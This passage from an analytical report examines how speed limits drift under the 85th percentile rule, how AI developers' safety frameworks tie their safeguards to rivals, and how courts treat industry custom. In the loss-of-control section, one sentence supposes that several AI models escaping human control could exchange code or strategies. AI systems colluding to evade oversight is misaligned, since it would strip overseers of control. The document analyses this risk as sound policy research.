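The other possible blind spot is neighbouring roads. The average site was only 1.7 miles long, so a driver might pass through it in two or three minutes without changing any habits. If a state raises limits on many roads at once, drivers may get used to higher speeds and carry them onto roads where the limit is the same as before. The model can include this by adding a term for M, the average limit on the surrounding roads:

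V = a + bL + cM

When all the limits rise together, the total response is b + c, but a study of one short road measures only b. For example, if b and c are both 0.2, the total response is 0.4, and a starting gap of 8 mph raises speeds by about 5 mph instead of the 2 mph that b alone would produce. Comparing the road with others nearby may hide more of the effect, because drivers on those roads may have sped up too. Most of the comparison roads in the federal study were within 5 miles of the site.

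There is some evidence for this kind of spillover. Grembek and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Casey and Lund in which higher speeds on some highways led to higher speeds on connecting local roads. Streetsblog USA's *Study when speed limits rise on interstates so do crash hot spots* (2024) reports new clusters of speeding-related crashes within a mile of interstates in Georgia, Oregon and Michigan after those states raised the interstates' limits. The second finding is weaker evidence for drift because it covers crashes in three places, and other changes, such as more traffic, could have contributed to them. The federal researchers checked five stretches of road next to their sites and saw almost no change in speed, but they considered five too few to draw a conclusion.

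Speeds can also rise for reasons unrelated to the limit. On rural interstates in Montana, both the median and the 85th percentile speed rose by 10 to 15 mph over nearly two decades. Grembek and colleagues consider the 85th percentile rule a very plausible explanation. But speeds kept rising in years when neither the road nor the speed law changed, and the loop cannot operate while the limit is fixed. In the model, *a* must have been rising, perhaps because cars became quieter and more stable.

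Montana also changed its limits because federal law changed, not because of speed surveys. The state raised its limit in 1987, when Congress allowed 65 mph on rural interstates, and dropped its numeric daytime limit in 1995, when Congress repealed the national maximum. So its record is good evidence that speeds can creep upward, but not that the 85th percentile rule is the cause.

The rule could still make such a trend worse. If a rises by 1 mph and engineers leave the limit alone, speeds rise by 1 mph. If they keep resetting the limit, speeds eventually rise by 1/(1 − b) mph, which is 1.25 mph when b is 0.2 and 2 mph when b is 0.5.

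### How small changes in speed affect deaths

The federal researchers considered the changes they measured too small to matter in practice. That view may be reasonable for travel times but is harder to defend for deaths.

The crash formula in the 2012 federal guide, with its exponent of 3.6 for fatal crashes, is a version of the power model developed by the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson. The usual exponents in Nilsson's model are 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for serious-injury crashes and 2 for all injury crashes. The 2 comes from the formula for kinetic energy, while the higher exponents best fitted Swedish data.

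At the 15 sites where the limit rose the most, the average speed increased from 36.7 to 37.5 mph. The power model predicts 9 percent more fatal crashes from that change. If average speeds on roads A and B rose in proportion to the 85th percentile, fatal crashes would increase by 20 percent on road A and by 92 percent on road B.

The crash counts in the federal study can't confirm or rule out an effect of the smaller size. At the 21 sites where agencies had raised limits close to the 85th percentile speed, total crashes fell by 8 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 19 percent to a rise of 4 percent. The researchers also combined fatal crashes with the far more common injury crashes, so a change in deaths alone would have been very hard to detect.

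Later work has revised the numbers but kept the basic pattern. According to Grembek and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Rune Elvik and others suggests that slowing traffic by 1 mph prevents 7 to 22 percent of fatal crashes, depending on the starting speed. An exponent of 5 gives about that range for speeds from 70 mph down to 20 mph. A change of 1 or 2 mph matters both in this model and in the exponential model that researchers also use, in which each extra mph raises crashes by the same percentage whatever the starting speed.

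### What happened after states raised their limits

The largest estimate of deaths from higher limits comes from Charles Farmer of IIHS. In *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (2019), Farmer compared yearly death rates per mile driven across US states from 1993 to 2017, adjusting for the general trend over time, unemployment, the share of young drivers and seat belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8.5 percent higher death rate on interstates and freeways (95 percent confidence interval 5.5 to 11.5) and a 2.8 percent higher rate on other roads (0.9 to 4.7). Farmer estimates that 36,760 fewer people would have died if the states had kept their 1993 limits.

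The freeway estimate is more reliable than the one for other roads, because a state's maximum limit usually applies to its freeways and the dates of the changes are known. But 23,122 of the estimated deaths, or 63 percent, were on other roads, where Farmer did not know how limits had changed. In ISHN's *Tracking the cost in lives of higher speed limits*, Farmer calls those data "a little bit murky". An earlier version of the analysis, *Relationship of traffic fatality rates to maximum state speed limits*, put the effect on other roads at 4 percent instead of 2.8. Neither version could account for differences between states in road improvements or safety campaigns.

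Farmer's freeway figure also gives a rough check on b. If deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed, traffic averaging 70 mph would have to speed up by about 1.4 mph to cause 8.5 percent more deaths. If raising the limit by 5 mph increases speeds by 1.4 mph, b is about 0.3, in the middle of the range that Grembek and colleagues report. This calculation assumes that higher speeds caused all of the extra deaths.

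More direct evidence from freeways supports the same conclusion. After Utah raised the limit on parts of an interstate from 75 to 80 mph, average speeds rose and drivers were more than twice as likely to exceed 80, according to IIHS's *Lower speed limits* (2026). On Texas freeways where the limit went from 70 to 75, fatal and injury crashes rose 14 percent.

Some researchers have disagreed. Lave and Elias argued in 1994 that higher interstate limits let the police move to more dangerous roads, and they found that the overall risk of death fell by 3 to 5 percent. Lund and Rauch had already replied in 1992 that rural interstates account for so few deaths that an increase there could disappear in a statewide total. Another team concluded in 1991 that the extra deaths faded after drivers had a year to adjust. Longer studies after the 1995 repeal still found more deaths.

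These studies show that higher limits probably lead to more deaths, but they don't show that a feedback loop between limits and driving speeds caused the limits to rise. Most states had maximum limits of 70 or 75 mph in the 1960s, before Congress imposed a 55 mph limit during the oil crisis, and many of the increases after 1995 restored those earlier limits. Texas fits the critics' description better, since its maximum went to 70 mph in 1996 and reached 85 by 2011, in steps of 5 mph. Even there, the figures show only the highest limit on any road in the state, and legislators may have wanted shorter journeys regardless of the survey results.

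### How California changed its law

California law pressured cities to keep raising speed limits as drivers sped up. Police generally could not use radar to enforce a limit unless a recent traffic survey justified it. When a new survey found faster driving, a city often had to choose between raising the limit and giving up radar enforcement on that road.

Grembek and colleagues wrote their review for a task force on traffic deaths that California's legislature created in 2018. They concluded that the 85th percentile rule can cause upward drift and suggested giving cities more freedom to set lower limits. They based their case for drift on Hauer's example and the Montana speeds, and did not follow any California street through repeated surveys.

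A 2021 California law, AB 43, lets a city keep its current speed limit after a new survey, or restore the previous one, if an earlier survey supported that limit and an engineer confirms that the road has gained no general traffic lanes since. Cities can also lower the limit by a further 5 mph on roads with many serious crashes or many pedestrians and cyclists, and they can set limits of 20 or 25 mph in some business districts.

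Keeping the old limit breaks the feedback loop whatever the value of b, because a survey that finds faster traffic no longer has to lead to a higher limit. But drivers may still speed up for other reasons, which would widen the gap between the limit and actual speeds. Grembek and colleagues cite a 2018 study of rural Montana which suggested that limits 5 mph below engineers' recommendations may reduce injuries, but limits 10 to 15 mph below may increase them. This is only one study of rural roads, but it is a reason to combine a low limit with enforcement or a narrower street.

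### How strong the case for drift is

The table shows how much drift the model predicts for the measured values of b. It assumes a road with a 35 mph limit and an 85th percentile speed of 43 mph, engineers who always apply the rule in full, and average speeds that rise in the same proportion. It leaves out rounding.

| Evidence | Response strength | Eventual rise in speed | Increase in fatal crashes |
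|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Cicchino, average speed in Boston | 0.02 | 0.2 mph | 2% |
| Federal Highway Administration, limits raised by 10 or 15 mph | 0.11 | 1.0 mph | 10% |
| Edinburgh's 20 mph limits | 0.13 | 1.2 mph | 12% |
| Grembek and colleagues, low end | 0.2 | 2.0 mph | 20% |
| Grembek and colleagues, high end | 0.4 | 5.3 mph | 60% |
| Grembek and colleagues, with stronger enforcement | 0.6 | 12 mph | 170% |

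The last row probably exaggerates the danger. Where the police enforce a limit strictly, few drivers exceed it by 8 mph, so a survey would give engineers little reason to raise it.

Researchers measured the response strengths, but the last two columns are inferences from a chain of assumptions. None of these studies followed a road through several rounds of surveys and new limits. Engineers also apply the rule less strictly than in the model. In the federal study, even newly raised limits were typically at the 58th percentile of drivers' speeds, well below the 85th.

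Speeds seem unlikely to keep rising indefinitely, because drivers would have to speed up by at least 1 mph in total for every 1 mph increase in the limit, and the highest estimate is 0.6 mph. Spillover between roads and slow changes in habit could add to these short-term estimates, but they would have to add at least 0.4 mph to even the highest one. A limited rise of one to five mph is plausible on roads where the limit starts well below the traffic speed, and under the power model even that could cause a substantial number of deaths.

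## How AI developers tie their safeguards to those of rivals

AI developers set their own safety limits, and several have reserved the right in their safety frameworks to change them in response to what a rival does. They do this through competitor clauses, which make their safeguards depend on those of rivals. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged risk relative to competitors' models, some explicitly and some implicitly.

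### How the clauses developed

Under its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It now applied if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own required safeguards in that case, because doing so would add only a little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation.

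This clause was in a footnote, but the policy itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opens with a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, that many people took this as a binding promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

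Anthropic dropped the implied promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers this the biggest change. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. That describes the 2024 clause well, but the 2023 exception was far narrower.

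Version 3.0 divides safeguards into two groups. Anthropic promises some of them whatever its rivals do, including its existing "ASL-3" protections against chemical and biological misuse, which combine filters on dangerous requests with access controls and security measures. The more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

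OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it can lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability only if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
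- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which set no minimum for safeguards relative to the rival's. They could still allow a change that caused many smaller harms, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

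When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from similar models released by other companies. OpenAI has to meet the four conditions only when it formally lowers its requirements, so a rival's weak safeguards could make a release look acceptable without the conditions applying.

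Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had no clause tying its safeguards to those of rivals. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that line in September 2025, but kept an allowance for weaker security when similar public models have weaker security, and a milder statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

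Meta built a comparison with other models into the threshold itself. In its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines as one that "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would reach the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon use a looser comparison, asking how much a model helps beyond the tools people already have. Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models among those tools.

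### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Appendix A contains the company's commitments related to competitors. The two strongest concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

One of Anthropic's standards applies when the company is in the lead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This standard is close to an independent limit because it doesn't depend on how careful the other companies are.

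But the duty to delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and delaying uses up the lead. If the nearest rival is three weeks behind, Anthropic has committed to delaying for about three weeks at most, however dangerous the model is. The critic CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026).

The other strong commitment applies when rivals have strong safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and delay its own work if necessary. This is a practice-based threshold that raises safeguards. But one careless company can prevent the commitment from applying, because the evidence has to cover every such competitor.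 If four rivals had excellent safeguards and a fifth had poor ones, this commitment would not oblige Anthropic to match the four.

Anthropic's weakest commitment, "general upleveling", covers individual safeguards and applies to models of any capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

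None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay a model when it has no clear lead and a rival's safeguards are weak. It would still have to maintain the protections that it promises unconditionally, and it would have to explain itself. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its next Risk Report must cover four things:

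- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover.

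Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from more modest safeguards and raises them if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. These might sound like two ways of writing the same rule, but they have different results when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. The table assumes that Anthropic has a highly capable model and no clear lead:

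| What Anthropic knows about rivals' safeguards | Under the 2024 clause | Under Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| They are clearly weak | It may lower its required safeguards | It has no duty to delay |
| It can't tell | It must keep its required safeguards | It has no duty to delay |
| They are clearly strong | It must keep its required safeguards | It must match them, and delay if necessary |

Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The middle row, where the two versions differ most, may therefore be the one that usually applies.

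### The November 2026 threshold statement

In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on observations of its existing ones. Anthropic's policy allows this because the company can meet the threshold in either of two ways: with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or with an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress to which automation plausibly contributes a lot.

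The day before, Anthropic had written in its published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". An earlier outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

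The statement alone doesn't bring either of Appendix A's strong commitments into force. An expected future model might count as one that Anthropic "will imminently develop", although Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the model or give a date. But the commitment for a company in the lead also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and the commitment to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about all of those rivals' safeguards. A finding about Anthropic's own rate of progress doesn't provide either kind of evidence. General upleveling was already in force because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

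The statement does affect other parts of the policy. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must examine a fuller version. Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold would mean when it made the filing.

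### The argument for competitor clauses

The reasoning behind these clauses depends on three premises:

1. A rival's model already poses the risk, because it has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards.
2. Lowering one's own safeguards to a similar level would add little to the total risk.
3. Keeping stricter safeguards would cost a careful developer influence and the ability to do safety research.

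If all three are true, strict safeguards are a heavy burden and protect very few people. Biosecurity offers a partial precedent, since regulators may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low when several already work with a virus. But Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories work under strict oversight, while frontier AI companies do not.

Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted together but each loses by acting alone. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on many developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, which could leave the world less safe than if the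 company had not paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that events since 2023 had undermined its original plan. It had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing them clear evidence that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Meanwhile, governments were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth.

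Anthropic also came to doubt that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the safeguards for future models to be easy to meet, but believed that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund also report the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

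These are good reasons to doubt that one company can meet every strict standard by itself, but weaker reasons to let the standard depend on what rivals do. If a safeguard is impossible to build, a company could choose not to build the model that needs it, as Anthropic's old policy implied. To justify going ahead instead, Anthropic has to argue that stopping alone would do little good or even cause harm.

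### What a developer can know about its rivals

A developer that wants to use a competitor clause has to judge whether the rival's model has the dangerous ability, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk much the same. If it got each judgment right 80 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

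Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and published test scores. These can exaggerate performance, and the scores may come from tests that aren't comparable. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider may not detect every safeguard by testing the finished product.

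Williams and colleagues are most concerned about errors that make a rival look more dangerous than it is. A company that overestimates a competitor's abilities or underestimates its safeguards will wrongly think it has permission to relax its own. Commercial pressure favours these errors because stricter safeguards take time and money.

OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation partly addresses the problem, because a company that can't confirm the facts can't use the clause. Companies can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The facts are easiest to establish for open-weight models, because any company can download one, measure its capabilities and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. A clause that applied only to rivals' open-weight models would avoid much of the guesswork.

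### Whether matching a rival adds little risk

The premise that a safeguard makes no difference if a rival lacks it is most plausible for deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon. If one company's model refuses, the terrorist can turn to another company's model that doesn't. But the refusal makes no difference at all only if every such person knows about the less restricted model and can easily switch to it.

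Suppose 100 people try to misuse a developer's model and its safeguards stop them all. A rival's equally capable model would help any of them. If 70 of them know this, and 80 percent of those 70 can switch, 56 get help from the rival's model. The developer's safeguards still stop the other 44. These figures are invented, but they show that a rival's weak safeguards don't make the developer's useless unless nearly everyone switches.

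Williams and colleagues doubt that everyone with bad intentions would switch to the most dangerous model. They may not know which model that is, and may use the best-known one instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but running an open-weight model can take more computing power and technical skill than typing into a website.

They think it even less likely that a second poorly protected model would give an attacker no additional help. Models have different strengths, so an attacker might use one for the chemistry and another for the software. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's model is already available may be giving attackers capabilities that the rival's model lacks.

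Harm from accidents, by contrast, tends to grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice or encourage a user's delusions. Suppose such a model seriously harms one in every million users. A rival with weak safeguards and 50 million users would then harm 50 people. If a second company with 50 million different users relaxes its safeguards to match, the total rises to 100. These cases would not meet OpenAI's test of "severe harm" unless they ran into the thousands.

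Loss of control over an AI system is also unlikely to fit the premise. Suppose that each of ten developers has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster on its own, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one model causes a disaster is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6 percent. The tenth developer adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the risk that the other nine have already created, and it could truthfully describe its contribution as small. But a world with ten such models is almost ten times as dangerous as a world with one.

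The developers' chances of causing a disaster may not be independent. If all ten used the same flawed training method, their models might tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster would be lower than 9.6 percent. But several models that escaped human control could do more harm by exchanging code or strategies, as Williams and colleagues warn. Neither possibility supports the idea that a rival's dangerous model makes one's own harmless.

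The premise therefore works best for misuse when an equally capable open-weight model is widely known and easy to run, and works poorly for accidents and loss of control. Loss of control is one of the main worries about models that could automate AI research, so Anthropic's case for those models has to rest mostly on the disadvantages of holding back.

### How small increases add up

Competitor clauses can raise the total risk even if every company judges its own contribution correctly. Suppose that ten companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each raises the total risk by 10 percent compared with the level just before. The risk ends up at

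1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times its original level. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe becomes a 2.6 percent chance, although no company has increased it by more than a tenth. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem.

OpenAI's clause rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk, but how much increase it allows in practice depends on the baseline each company uses. If each company measures from the latest level, ten increases of 10 percent in a row might each look acceptable. Measured from the original level, two such increases total 21 percent and three total 33 percent, so a limit of 20 percent above the original level would allow only the first.

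Safeguards can also fall suddenly if one company abandons strong safeguards and several others use their clauses at once to avoid a commercial disadvantage. The least responsible company then sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would limit the fall. If every company made and kept the same promise, none could undercut the others, and safeguards would settle just above those of the laxest developer. But that level could still be very low, and a company that had not made the promise could lower it further.

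Courts in some places have rejected similar reasoning about responsibility. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Yet some courts would hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they jointly caused. An AI company that recognised a danger and then removed its safeguards because a rival had none might find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

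### What holding back costs

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company needs to stay near the front of AI development (Amodei, 2026). He says a leading company can create a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy those practices to compete. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. By his account, rivals almost always became more interested in those practices after hearing this from a few candidates. He also considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

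The same essay concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can influence others without being first, although being first helps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on both concessions to argue that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by racing to build more powerful AI itself, and that it could encourage better safety practices from second place. If so, a delay that left Anthropic behind the leader but still near the front would take away only some of its influence.

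How much a company loses by being more cautious than its rivals also depends on what it does. Stopping all development for a year could put it far behind, but it might lose very little by keeping a good misuse filter. Anthropic reports that it introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost. A reputation for safety can even attract customers and staff, as Amodei's recruiting story suggests. The third premise is therefore a much stronger argument against long pauses than for weaker everyday safeguards.

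Anthropic's recent conduct shows that a company can hold back a little without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed a major training run by six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

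Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If Anthropic kept up the waiting period throughout a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that this is nowhere near enough. Even if six more generations of models came between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, six waiting periods would total only 84 days.

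How far one company can go alone depends on how much time safety work takes. If a few extra weeks are enough, a company near the front can probably take them. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no company could manage alone without falling far behind. On that view, Anthropic is right that it faces a collective action problem, but the solution would be an agreement that binds everyone. Lifland favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China, with development resuming only if those talks failed.

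### The case for a more modest promise

Williams and Freund came to view version 3.0 more favourably after studying it closely. They had worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent governments a strong signal of danger, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the footnote had already made the promise conditional.

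Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had. It could have left the promise in place and honoured it, which in its own view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have left the promise in place and relied on the footnote, which would have given it a reason to describe its own added risk as small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, admit that it would not stop alone, and give the public more information. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think a company should be honest about its limits and not leave promises in place that it won't follow.

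The new policy does give outsiders more information. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they explain why the company decided to go ahead. Its published safety goals make its progress easier to check. Williams and Freund also welcome general upleveling because it encourages companies to copy their rivals' better safeguards.

Anthropic still has an incentive to play down risk. It has to publish its comparison with competitors only if it first concludes that the industry's overall risk is high. This could make it reluctant to reach that conclusion, just as the old policy could make it reluctant to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, and its policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

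Williams and Freund believe that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its rivals. For example, it could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

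## When common industry practice becomes the required standard

Competitor clauses are voluntary, but common practice can bind companies that never agreed to follow it. Courts may compare the care a company took with the care its peers took, and legislators may refer to the industry's best practice in a statute.

### How courts treat custom

When someone sues over an accident, an American court usually asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Defendants often argue that everyone else in their business does the same thing. The best-known reply to that argument comes from a case about two tugboats.

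In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard storm warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working radio. Most tug owners on the coast didn't supply radios, although a suitable set was cheap. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that it "never may set its own tests".

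Under this ruling, custom is evidence of due care, but the court decides how much care the law requires. A company that takes fewer precautions than its peers is in a weak position, because the peers have shown that the precautions are practical. Matching its peers puts a company in a stronger position, but a court can still find that the whole industry was careless.

Hand later proposed a test that doesn't mention custom at all. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a precaution is required if

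B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a radio costs $50 a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing a barge worth $100,000. The radio prevents an expected loss of $100 a year, so the owner should buy one even if no other tug has one. The difficulty for AI is that nobody has a reliable estimate of P for a catastrophe.

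Courts give custom more weight in medicine. In most American states, a doctor accused of malpractice has traditionally had a good defence if other competent doctors would have done the same. Judges and jurors rarely know enough medicine to say a whole profession is wrong, and the profession has learned from treating many patients.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a famous exception. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects about 1 in 25,000 people of that age. Barbara Helling was 32 when her doctors finally tested her, and she had already lost much of her sight. Washington State's Supreme Court held the doctors liable because the test was simple and cheap. But if each test cost $10, finding one case would cost about $250,000, not counting the cost of false alarms. Most other courts did not follow the ruling.

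Another argument for deferring to custom depends on who gets hurt. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner argued that custom is most trustworthy when the potential victims are an industry's own customers, who can pay for more care or go elsewhere. Richard Epstein later argued that courts should defer to custom when the parties have a contract, as tug and barge owners usually do.

AI resembles medicine in that few jurors could judge a developer's safeguards without help. But most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be strangers to the developer, who may give their safety too little weight, as drivers do with pedestrians when choosing a speed. AI developers also have only a few years of practice and almost no catastrophes to learn from. The case for deferring to their customs is therefore much weaker than the case for deferring to those of doctors.

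### The industry's own account of its practice

Before a court or a legislature can refer to common practice, someone has to establish what it is. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has done much of this work for frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological threats reports an "emerging consensus" among Forum members and outside experts that a model crosses an important threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. All six members use some version of this threshold.

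Amazon's threshold applies if a model would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Anthropic's applied if the model could "significantly assist" someone with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying one. A model that took a beginner halfway to a weapon might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

Every version also depends on an undefined word such as "significant" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that agreeing on a definition may be useful. So the companies agree on which danger to watch for, but not on how much of it is too much.

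The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares fixed and moving baselines. It warns that a moving baseline lets small increases in risk build up, which it calls "risk creep", while a fixed one ignores threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Forum suggests, as one option, that developers promise safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. How strict that would be depends on what "baseline" means. If it means the best safeguards in the industry, most companies would have to improve. If it means typical safeguards, only the worst companies would have to improve, and if it means the weakest safeguards on the market, the promise would require almost nothing. The Forum also says that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public debate and cannot be left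 to developers alone.

### Who sets the acceptable level in AI law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't, however, require them to adopt any particular best practice.

The legislature did define how big a catastrophe has to be. It used the same figures as OpenAI's governance framework, 50 people and $1 billion, but counted serious injuries as well as deaths. Like that framework, the act sets no probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so each developer decides for itself.

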